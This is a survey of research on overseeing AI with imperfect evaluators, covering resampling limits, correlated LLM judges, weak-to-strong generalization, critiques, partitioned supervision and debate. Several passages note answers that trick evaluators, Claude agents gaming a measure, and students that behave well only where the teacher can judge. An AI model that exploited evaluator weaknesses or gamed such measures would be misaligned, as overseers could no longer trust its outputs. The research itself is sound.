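Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan gave an early demonstration of the ceiling on resampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They collected at least 200 programs from each model for every exercise in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They accepted the programs that passed the ordinary tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check which of those were correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling would have let those models match GPT-4o.

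Tasks also differ in difficulty, and each failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard, so a program that passes the tests after earlier failures is less likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues modelled a small Llama model that solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, where 58% of tasks are easy and the tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. On these figures, a program that passes at the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% after one failure and 42% after two. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the overseer should give up after two failed attempts. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined.

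Iyengar's later analysis seems to show the opposite. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch but it makes fewer of them. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, every correct program passes, and wrong programs pass at the HumanEval rates, then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct and 97% of the strong model's. The strong model's accepted programs are less likely to be correct when the overseer gives it harder work. If it is right only 10% of the time and 31% of its mistakes still pass, 26% of its accepted programs are correct.

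When an evaluator gives scores instead of verdicts and the overseer takes the top-scoring answer, accuracy is limited by how often answers at the very top of the scale are correct. Iyengar tested this with a score that combines many weak evaluators. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language models accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same score reached about 43%, while a single language model's verdicts reached 46% to 49%. Selecting by score can also favor answers that trick the evaluator, even without any training. Zhang cites work in which picking the answers a language model rated highest inflated its ratings much as training against it had.

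An overseer with no evaluator can take the system's most common answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that this works only on questions where that answer is correct. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B, given enough samples, produced at least one correct answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was correct on only about 43%.

### Asking for a second opinion

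The overseer can also have several evaluators check each answer. If their errors are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds by 4 again. After three acceptances, an answer from the task with 30% correct answers is correct 96% of the time, compared with 63% after one. On the harder task, three acceptances raise the figure from 11% to 66%, and five raise it to 97%. But if the evaluators all make the same errors, the figures stay at 63% and 11% however many accept the answer.

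Even a small overlap in the evaluators' errors limits how accurate the accepted answers can be. Suppose every evaluator accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, and all other errors are independent. A majority vote among a very large panel would then accept every correct answer and only those wrong ones. On the easier task, 90% of accepted answers would be correct, but on the harder one only 38%.

The hope that larger panels are more reliable goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100%. With nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time, because majority voting also amplifies a tendency to be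 wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the independence premise on nine language models from seven companies. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two responses. For the first three datasets, the correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

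Kohli measured how strongly each pair of models' errors were correlated and converted the average correlation φ into a number of effective votes. For k voters, this is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI, the correlation φ was 0.39, so nine models carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single model | Prediction for independent votes | Effective votes |
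|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

When all nine models agreed on an MNLI item, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Weighting each model by its known accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid–Skene, which estimates each voter's error rates from the pattern of agreement without using the correct labels, lowered it to 70.7%. This is probably because voters who share a mistake agree with each other, and the method rates them as more reliable for it. Across the four datasets, the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Dropping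 a voter worked better in some cases. For six of the nine models, removing that model alone made the panel more accurate on MNLI.

An overseer without correct labels can't tell which single model is best, and in that case a panel is still safer than a model picked at random, which would have been right about 67.5% of the time on MNLI. Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most of the crowd read differently. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the nine models still had only 2.7 effective votes on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. They had the fewest effective votes of all on RewardBench, which doesn't rely on a crowd's majority.

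Asking the same model repeatedly is even worse. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors in a model's repeated votes. By Kohli's formula, any number of such votes is worth at most about one and a half independent votes. Rerunning a test suite adds nothing, because it accepts the same wrong program every time.

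Whether extra votes improve selection depends on which answers they let through. Iyengar drew votes at random from eight language models and compared one vote with a majority of nine. On MATH-500, using the majority raised the acceptance rate slightly for correct answers, from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also for wrong ones, from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of the two rates (TPR/FPR) therefore fell a little, and the accuracy of the chosen answers hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models, and a majority of nine votes almost always accepts an answer that most voters accept. On GPQA, fewer wrong answers were accepted by most of the models. Using nine votes there cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the accuracy of the chosen answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

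### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

An overseer might hope that better models would make more independent evaluators. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the opposite among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

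(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them by chance, and this measure gives them a score of 0. Models that always agree score 1. On multiple-choice questions, the measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

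Similarity matters even with a single evaluator, because an evaluator is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model had scored ten points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test.

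These are correlations among models from 2024 and earlier, and Goel and colleagues don't know why the mistakes converge, but Kohli's newer panel fits the pattern. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies, so using models from several developers doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. People's errors seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that labels from ten people carry as much information as four to six independent votes, although the estimate treats the people as interchangeable. An overseer therefore gains more from adding an evaluator that fails differently, such as a person or a test that runs the program, than from adding another language model of the same kind.

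### How many true labels an evaluator can save

To find the ceiling, the overseer has to know how often the system is right and how often the evaluator errs. Estimating either rate requires some answers whose correctness she has established by other means. She can use the evaluator's verdicts to reduce the number of these answers she needs. To estimate how often the system is right, she takes the average verdict on a large set of answers, then corrects it by the average difference between truth and verdict on a small set with true labels.

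Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method using random samples can do better than a refined version of this one. The most it can save is a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and truth. In the notation used here,

ρ² = c(1 − c)J² / (s(1 − s))

They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the evaluator's verdicts are correct no more often than the system's answers. Such an evaluator can at best halve the number of true labels needed, however many verdicts it supplies.

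Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. Among 1,000 answers, it rejects 90 of the 100 wrong ones but also 90 of the 900 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ², the squared correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the true labels, is 0.39, and the overseer needs about 610 true labels to match the precision of 1,000 labels without the evaluator.

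Using the verdicts without correction can be much worse than doing without them. Suppose a weak model supplies the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions, and several stronger models are each right wherever the weak model is right. Every further question a stronger model gets right then contradicts the key and lowers that model's score by a point, so the scores rank the stronger models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

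Dorner and colleagues calculated the possible savings on real benchmarks and found that the factor was usually below two, and often well below it. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit applies most clearly to questions of specialist knowledge. It doesn't apply to tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, since the evaluator can then be right more often than the system.

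### Telling two stronger chess engines apart

An overseer may also have to choose between two advisers who are both far better than she is. A chess experiment, so far only a thought experiment, would test how well she can do this. A club player gets advice from two much stronger engines and doesn't know which is better. In one version she sees only the move each engine recommends and its score. In another she can also study the continuations they expect, and in a third she can use the engines however she likes. The experimenter compares her results with those she gets when she has only one of the engines. If she can tell which engine is better, she should play almost as well with both as with the better one alone.

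How hard this is depends on where the better engine's advantage lies. An engine rated 300 points higher than another scores about 85% in games against it. If that advantage is spread evenly and independently over 30 moves, even a judge who could measure the exact value of every move would identify the better engine from a single pair of moves only about 57% of the time. A club player would do worse. If she prefers the better engine's move 52% of the time, she needs about 1,700 comparisons for a 95% chance that the majority favors the better engine. This assumes that her errors are independent. If she instead keeps siding with the weaker engine because its moves are closer to her own, more comparisons would only make her surer of the wrong choice.

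If rare blunders decide the games, the two engines' advice is equally good on most moves, and failing to tell them apart on those moves does no harm. Suppose the weaker engine blunders once in 100 moves and the player recognises a blunder when she sees the two recommendations side by side. She then has a 95% chance of catching one within 300 moves. A short trial could still mislead her, since a run of 20 moves would contain no blunder 82% of the time. She would do better to skip the moves on which the engines agree and focus on those where their scores differ sharply.

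A weak judge can therefore be much more useful when failures are rare but obvious than when quality consists of many small advantages. A program that sometimes deletes its user's files is closer to the first case, and a choice between two research plans is probably closer to the second. The judge must also be able to recognize the failures. A strong chess engine's worst move may look fine to a club player until someone shows her the reply that refutes it.

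In the version without restrictions, it is much easier for the player to make the engines play each other and count the wins, which takes no skill at chess. If the better engine won 85% of games, it would win a majority of five games 97% of the time, though the strongest engines draw so often that she might need many more games. An overseer can similarly compare two programs by running them, but not two pieces of advice whose results will take decades to appear.

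## When a strong model learns more than its weak teacher knows

An overseer can also train a stronger model (the student) on labels from a weak evaluator (the teacher). Since 2023, researchers have often found that the student does better than the teacher, which is called weak-to-strong generalization.

Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80% of them right. It judges by individual words, so it mislabels sarcastic reviews. A large model that has read millions of reviews can already recognise sarcasm and knows what a positive review is. It needs the labels only to identify the task as sorting by sentiment rather than by length or genre. Because there are few plausible tasks, a few labels are enough, even if some are wrong. But the large model could also learn to reproduce the small model's labels, including its mistakes, and that rule fits the labels perfectly.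 The large model will be more accurate than the small one only if it learns to sort by sentiment instead.

### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the term in an experiment they ran at OpenAI in 2023. They wanted to know how well people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they put a small model in the person's place. For each task they took three steps:

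1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect teaching.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

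If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same model trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The tasks were answering yes-or-no questions adapted from 22 language benchmarks, finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, which is called reward modelling.

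| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to 0.4 or more when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each labelling examples for a larger one |
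| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Letting the student first read the conversations without the ratings |

No single remedy worked on every task. The chain of models helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, so the weakest results were on the task that matters most. Using a larger teacher may not help much there. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a teacher with half a billion parameters matched human preferences 62.5% of the time on average, and one fourteen times larger matched them 65.7%.

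Later work has raised the PGR sharply in at least one case. Two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days improving earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, reports that a team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000. It also reports that the agents sometimes gamed the measure in ways Anthropic had not expected, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in a production model. The result therefore shows that a method can nearly close the gap for one pair of models on one dataset, but not that it will work elsewhere.

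### What the student learns first

Training changes a model fastest along features it already represents strongly. A large language model represents sentiment strongly, so labels that mostly follow sentiment push it in a consistent direction. In the model's representation, the teacher's mistakes appear as scattered exceptions, which take longer to learn.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give an exact version of this for a simple neural network. They break the teacher's predictions down into patterns. After training for a time t, the student has learned a share

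1 − e^(−ψt)

of each pattern, where ψ measures how strongly the student's network represents it. Suppose that the correct rule has ψ = 1 and the teacher's mistakes have ψ = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the rule and only 5% of the mistakes. At t = 500, it has learned 99% of the mistakes too.

Burns and colleagues found signs of the same process in language models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the correct answers. The probe was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time after the model had trained on a weak teacher's labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to identify from the model's activations.

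The remedy that worked best on language tasks was a confidence loss, a term added to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method depends on the student's initial answers being right, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was not much stronger than its teacher. It would presumably also do harm if the overseer wanted something unusual, because it would help the student overrule her.

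### How the teacher's mistakes get in

A student with enough data and training time also learns its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw this happen before their students had finished one pass through the training data. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a weak overseer doesn't have. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on examples left out of training gained only about five of the 15 points.

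A student picks up its teacher's mistakes more easily when it can predict them. In one test, Burns and colleagues built teachers that used only some of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce all their mistakes. It largely did so and hardly improved on the teachers. They then trained students on correct labels, with enough reversed at random to match the teachers' accuracy exactly, and these students were much more accurate than their labels. Random errors in rewards also do less harm than repeatable ones.

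*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows for a regression model that a student trained on biased labels does not converge to the truth, however many labels it gets. Mixing in data from the student's earlier training generally doesn't help either, because that data has its own biases.

Having several teachers can help if they make different mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learned during training how much weight to give each weak teacher. It usually gave the most weight to the best one, without being told how accurate each one was. This would work less well with teachers that make the same mistakes, as language models from different companies often do.

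### When to stop training

Oliveira and Paquette also worked out how much a student can gain by stopping in time. Their teacher is a network of limited size that has learned the correct labels as well as it can. The student is a network of the same kind but infinitely wide, and it sees only the teacher's predictions. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth, on a scale where a network that always answers zero has an error of 1. Whatever the stopping time,

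student's error ≥ (teacher's error)²

If the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's can fall at best to the square of that, 0.0001, because the student can avoid copying most of the teacher's error. Suppose the target is a single pattern. On average, this teacher reproduces 99% of it, and the missing 1% contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, to the squared error. The other 0.0099 comes from the teacher's particular random wiring, and a student that stops training early enough learns little of it.

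For such targets, the best stopping time does achieve this improvement, up to a constant factor. If the student stops later, its error is roughly the teacher's error raised to a power ρ between 1 and 2:

ρ = (3α − k − 2γ) / (α − k)

Here the inputs have d dimensions and the teacher has d^α neurons. The target's complexity is k, and γ is the complexity of the patterns the student has learned by the time it stops. The formula applies when γ lies between (α + k)/2 and α. With d = 10, α = 5 and k = 2, the teacher has 100,000 neurons and an error of about 1 in 1,000. The results, ignoring constant factors, are:

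| When the student stops | Its error |
|---|---|
| Before it has learned the target | About 1 |
| Once it has learned the target (γ = 2) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After about 100 times as much training (γ = 4) | 1 in 100,000 |
| After about 10,000 times as much training (γ = 6) | 1 in 1,000, as bad as the teacher's |

The student therefore has a wide margin before it loses the whole gain. But factors other than timing can also limit or eliminate it. If the teacher is too small to represent the target, the student learns nothing useful from it. If the target is mostly simple but has a small complex part that the teacher can't represent, that part can remain in the student's error at every stopping time and limit the gain to a constant factor. Even when the teacher can represent both parts, the student may need so long to learn the complex one that it picks up some of the teacher's mistakes about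 the simple one. In one such case, the best possible ρ is 5/3.

The results depend on an unproved assumption that the random networks behave like simpler Gaussian ones, although simulations match the formulas closely. The theoretical model also leaves out prior knowledge. The large model in the film example already knew about sarcasm, but the student here starts from zero, with only a tendency to learn simple patterns first. It can therefore filter out the teacher's accidental errors but can't supply anything the teacher lacks.

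### How many labels to use

Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as stopping training early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show this for linear regression in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student has the same form as its teacher and trains until it fits every label. The teacher learns p coefficients from noisy data, then labels m new examples for the student.

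If m is at least p, the labels determine every coefficient and the student copies the teacher exactly. If m is smaller, the student keeps only the part of the teacher's solution that the m examples cover, which tends to be the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the teacher's solution is more reliable in those directions, the student loses more noise than signal, but with too few labels it loses too much signal. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses both in equal proportion and can't beat the teacher.

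Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the variance of the inputs in the i-th direction is i^(−a), so fewer directions matter as a grows. In their simulations, the teacher had 400 coefficients and 200 noisy examples.

| a | Noise in the teacher's data | Number of labels with which the student beat the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | More than about 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | Any number tested |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | More than about 38 |
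| 2.2 | 2 | One or two, or more than about 29 |

In every row the gain shrinks to nothing as the number of labels approaches 400. For a between 1 and 2 and low noise σ², the smallest useful number of labels is approximately

m* = [c(1 − g) / ((2 − a)σ²g)]^(1/(a − 1)), where c = [(π/a) / sin(π/a)]^a

and g, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of the teacher's error comes from noise. When a = 1.8, halving the noise multiplies m* by about 2.4. A student needs more labels to beat a cleaner teacher, because it has less noise to filter out and loses just as much signal if it has too few labels.

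Zeinalpour and Najafi also analyse a student with more features than its teacher. Let s be the share of directions that carry signal and r the student's number of features divided by p. If the teacher has fewer features than there are signal directions, let Λ be the shortfall divided by p. When there are fewer labels than student features, the student wins only if m/p lies between the two values of

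[r + 3s − Λ ± √((r + 3s − Λ)² − 16sr)] / 4

With p = 400, 20 signal directions, 16 teacher features and 320 student features, the student beats its teacher when it has about 45 to 143 labels. Above that range it does worse than its teacher, but it does better again with more than about 650 labels. By then the labels far outnumber the student's features, so its limited size filters out the teacher's errors, and extra labels only make its estimates more precise. Extra labels therefore hurt mainly when nothing else limits what the student can copy.

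These are linear models with idealised data. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite one large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even though the student was much larger than its teacher. That result fits the upper end of the range but doesn't test the formulas.

### Harmless and harmful overfitting

A student can also learn something its teacher cannot recognise. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) explain how in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, using a model of image recognition. Suppose a dog's face is easy to recognise and its tail is hard. The teacher recognises only faces, so it labels pictures with a face correctly and guesses when a picture shows only a tail. Some pictures show both. The teacher labels these correctly because of the face, and the student, which can recognise tails, learns from them that a tail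 also indicates a dog.

Whether this works depends on the amount of data. With a limited number of pictures, the student eventually fits every label, including the wrong ones. This overfitting is harmless if the student has also learned the tails, and harmful if it has mostly memorised irrelevant background. The boundary depends on

R = n × b² × h⁴ / (σ⁴ × d)

where n is the number of labelled pictures, b the share that contain both signals, h the strength of the hard signal, σ the strength of the background noise and d the size of the input. Above some constant, the student's error becomes very small. Below another constant, its error is at least 0.12 times the share of pictures with only the hard signal. If half as many pictures contain both signals, the student needs four times as many pictures.

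In a simulation by Oh and colleagues, the teacher was right 85.1% of the time. With 75 pictures (R of about 0.5), the student fitted all the teacher's labels and did about as well as the teacher. With 2,000 (R of about 13.5), it also fitted all the labels but clearly beat the teacher. With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early in training, when it still disagreed with roughly 15% of the labels. With further training, it agreed with more of the labels but became less accurate. An overseer who judged progress by agreement with the labels would therefore have trained the student for too long.

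A test on altered pictures of handwritten digits gave less clear results. The student did 1.4 points worse than its teacher with 500 pictures, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. This pattern fits the theory, but most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

### A student that predicts its teacher

The students in these theories see inputs and labels but have no information about where the labels came from, and none of them models its teacher in order to please it. A language model trained on human writing, by contrast, has learned a lot about what people believe, overlook and approve of. For such a student, a reviewer's mistakes may follow from a rule it already represents well, such as "what a hurried reader would say", rather than being scattered exceptions. In Oliveira and Paquette's formula, the mistakes would then have as large a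 ψ as the truth, and no stopping time could separate the two.

Burns and colleagues raised this problem themselves and tested an extreme case of it. They added the teacher's answer to every question, so that the student could imitate the teacher just by reading it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it. Imitation was far easier in this experiment than it would be in practice, but the results showed that the gains depended on the teachers' answers being hard for the students to predict.

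In the main experiment, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. This result may not hold for human teachers. The teachers in the experiment were small language models, and the students' training had not prepared them to predict what small language models get wrong. A larger model will probably be better at predicting people, so it could copy more of a human teacher's mistakes.

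A student could also behave well only where its teacher can judge its behavior. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which strong models followed weak supervision on questions the supervisor understood but remained misaligned on others. Burns and colleagues' plan for using weak-to-strong methods assumes that the student has no long-term goals of its own and so no reason to deceive its teacher.

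### Comments instead of labels

A teacher that can't answer a question correctly may still give useful feedback on a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues had a weak model comment on a strong model's answers, which the strong model then revised. A comment could be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case.

| Test | Strong model alone | After the weak model's comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
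| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain on AIME was two problems out of 60, though the weak model alone got only 40% right. On GPQA Diamond, the comments helped more when the strong model had 16 attempts at each question. With comments, at least one attempt was correct for 90.4% of the questions, compared with 83.8% without them. But an overseer would still have to identify the correct attempt.

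Jin and colleagues didn't test a strong model that revised its answers without any comments, so some of the gain may come from the second try. One of their comparisons suggests that the second try matters on IFEval. When they reused comments that had, where possible, turned a right answer into a wrong one, the strong model still reached 88.0% with 16 attempts, compared with 77.8% without comments and 90.8% with ordinary comments. On GPQA Diamond, the same kind of bad comment removed the whole gain, so the content of the comments mattered more there.

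They then trained the strong model to do without the comments. The strong model writes an answer, the weak model comments on it, and training moves the word probabilities the strong model gives without the comment towards those it gives with the comment. After each round, the strong model writes new answers and gets new comments. The strong model's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, its score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. An overseer would need correct answers to find that peak and use it.

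Jin and colleagues also used correct answers to filter the training comments, keeping a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The weak model didn't need to know the right answer, but the system needed another way to check it. The method therefore suits tasks where the final answer can be checked reliably but useful advice is scarce. Its comments have not yet been shown to help when nobody can check the result.

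### Experts who can only rule things out

Specialists often know that an answer is wrong without knowing which one is right. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease but not know what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

Suppose that each question has K possible answers and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" gives the correct answer. A "no" rules out one option, and the overseer checks whether the AI system chose it. A wrong answer from the system matches the ruled-out option one time in K − 1. If q is the share of its answers that avoid the ruled-out option, its accuracy is therefore

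A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Each "no" carries less information than a full label. To match the precision of one correct answer, the overseer needs

1 + (K − 2)/A

of them, which is about 3.9 with four options and an accuracy of 0.7, and about 12.4 with ten options. She can also use the "yes" answers. With four options, 1,000 questions to specialists would yield about 250 correct answers and 750 exclusions, which together are worth about 440 full labels.

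The method assumes the specialists are right, and multiplying by K − 1 magnifies the effect of their mistakes. If specialists with four options wrongly rejected their own field 10% of the time and made no other errors, the estimate from exclusions would be about 64% for a system that is actually 70% accurate. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options and a specialist for each one, which a diagnosis may have but a research plan doesn't. Within those limits, the estimate can also guide improvement. Yin and colleagues used it as the score in an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents improved.

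### Do laboratory teachers err as people do?

The most common objection to this research is that a small language model is a poor stand-in for a person. A small model makes mistakes because it lacks ability, and a larger model trained on similar text can often avoid those mistakes. People also make mistakes because they are biased, hurried or unclear about the question, and a strong model that learns from them may share those errors or easily predict them.

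*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) gives this objection some support. It separates labelling errors caused by ambiguity in the task from errors specific to a model. People made more errors of the matching kind when they thought a task's categories or concepts were unclear. More advanced models and better instructions reduced the model-specific errors but hardly changed those caused by ambiguity. If the same holds for students and teachers, a strong student will correct much of what a small model gets wrong but less of what people get wrong.

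Burns and colleagues accept that the type of error matters. They made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places, such as on the longest questions or on the questions hardest for the strong model. The PGR varied widely across these sets. They proposed testing the method with human teachers, such as children supervising the strongest models or adults labeling examples outside their expertise. These tests would answer the objection more directly than further experiments with small models.

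"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" has a better reply to a related worry, that the students had already seen the test questions in their earlier training. In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, taught models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The PGR was still between about 0.4 and 0.6, so a student can surpass its teacher on a task that nobody has shown it. But AlexNet's mistakes are no more like a human's than a small language model's are.

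When people label which response they prefer, their labels partly define what the student should learn. A student that departs from those labels may be correcting their mistake or going against what they want, and the PGR can't be used to distinguish the two unless somebody has decided what the correct answer is. In the reward-modelling experiment, human preferences served as the correct answers and the small model's labels as the flawed ones. An overseer of a more capable system has only her own labels, so she would need another way to find out which of her judgments she would change if she understood more.

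## How debate protocols are designed to withstand a judge's errors

In a debate, two AI systems answer a question and take turns arguing, and a weaker judge decides which one won. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a strong system's answer alone, because the other system gains by showing it to her. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training systems to play this game, rewarding each one only for winning. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than lying convincingly, which would make honesty the best way to win.

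### Narrowing a large question to a small one

Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport would arrive in time, rather than compare every destination. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali was better than Alaska.

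Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all, but she can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half the same way. After 20 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debates before a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same large class that interactive proofs can settle.

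The method depends on the judge getting that last small question right. If she mistakes 91 (7 × 13) for a prime, Alice can count it as one, and if Bob narrows the dispute to 91, the judge will side with Alice. This error is exploitable because training rewards Alice every time she steers a debate to 91. Random errors do less damage. If the judge misjudged each number 10% of the time by chance, 10% of the debates would end wrongly, but the majority result of several debates would nearly always be right.

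Irving and colleagues recognize that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, but they argue that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' strength limits what debate can achieve. Experiments are needed to find out whether people are above that level.

### Random errors and a debate about probabilities

People often disagree even about small questions, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. The halving method fails when each step involves chance, because Alice can pick a series of outcomes that are each plausible but almost impossible together. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

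*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a debate protocol that works for procedures people could carry out themselves if they had enough time. One example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. A researcher writes a plan: find the studies, drop those with clear flaws, keep the randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and analyse the results. One AI system, Alice, carries out the plan in writing, and another, Bob, looks for mistakes. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, Bob could point to one wrong step and a single human judgment would settle the debate, however long the record was.

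When answers vary, each step of the record works as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes". She might put the chance that a person finds a clear flaw in a certain study at 75%.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole-number part. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random, so neither can pick a convenient outcome.
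3. If the result is at most 0.75, Alice records a "yes", and otherwise a "no".
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute the probability. The judge then puts the question to people many times. Bob wins if the share who answer "yes" is too far from 75%, and Alice wins if it is close enough.

If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record decides the debate.

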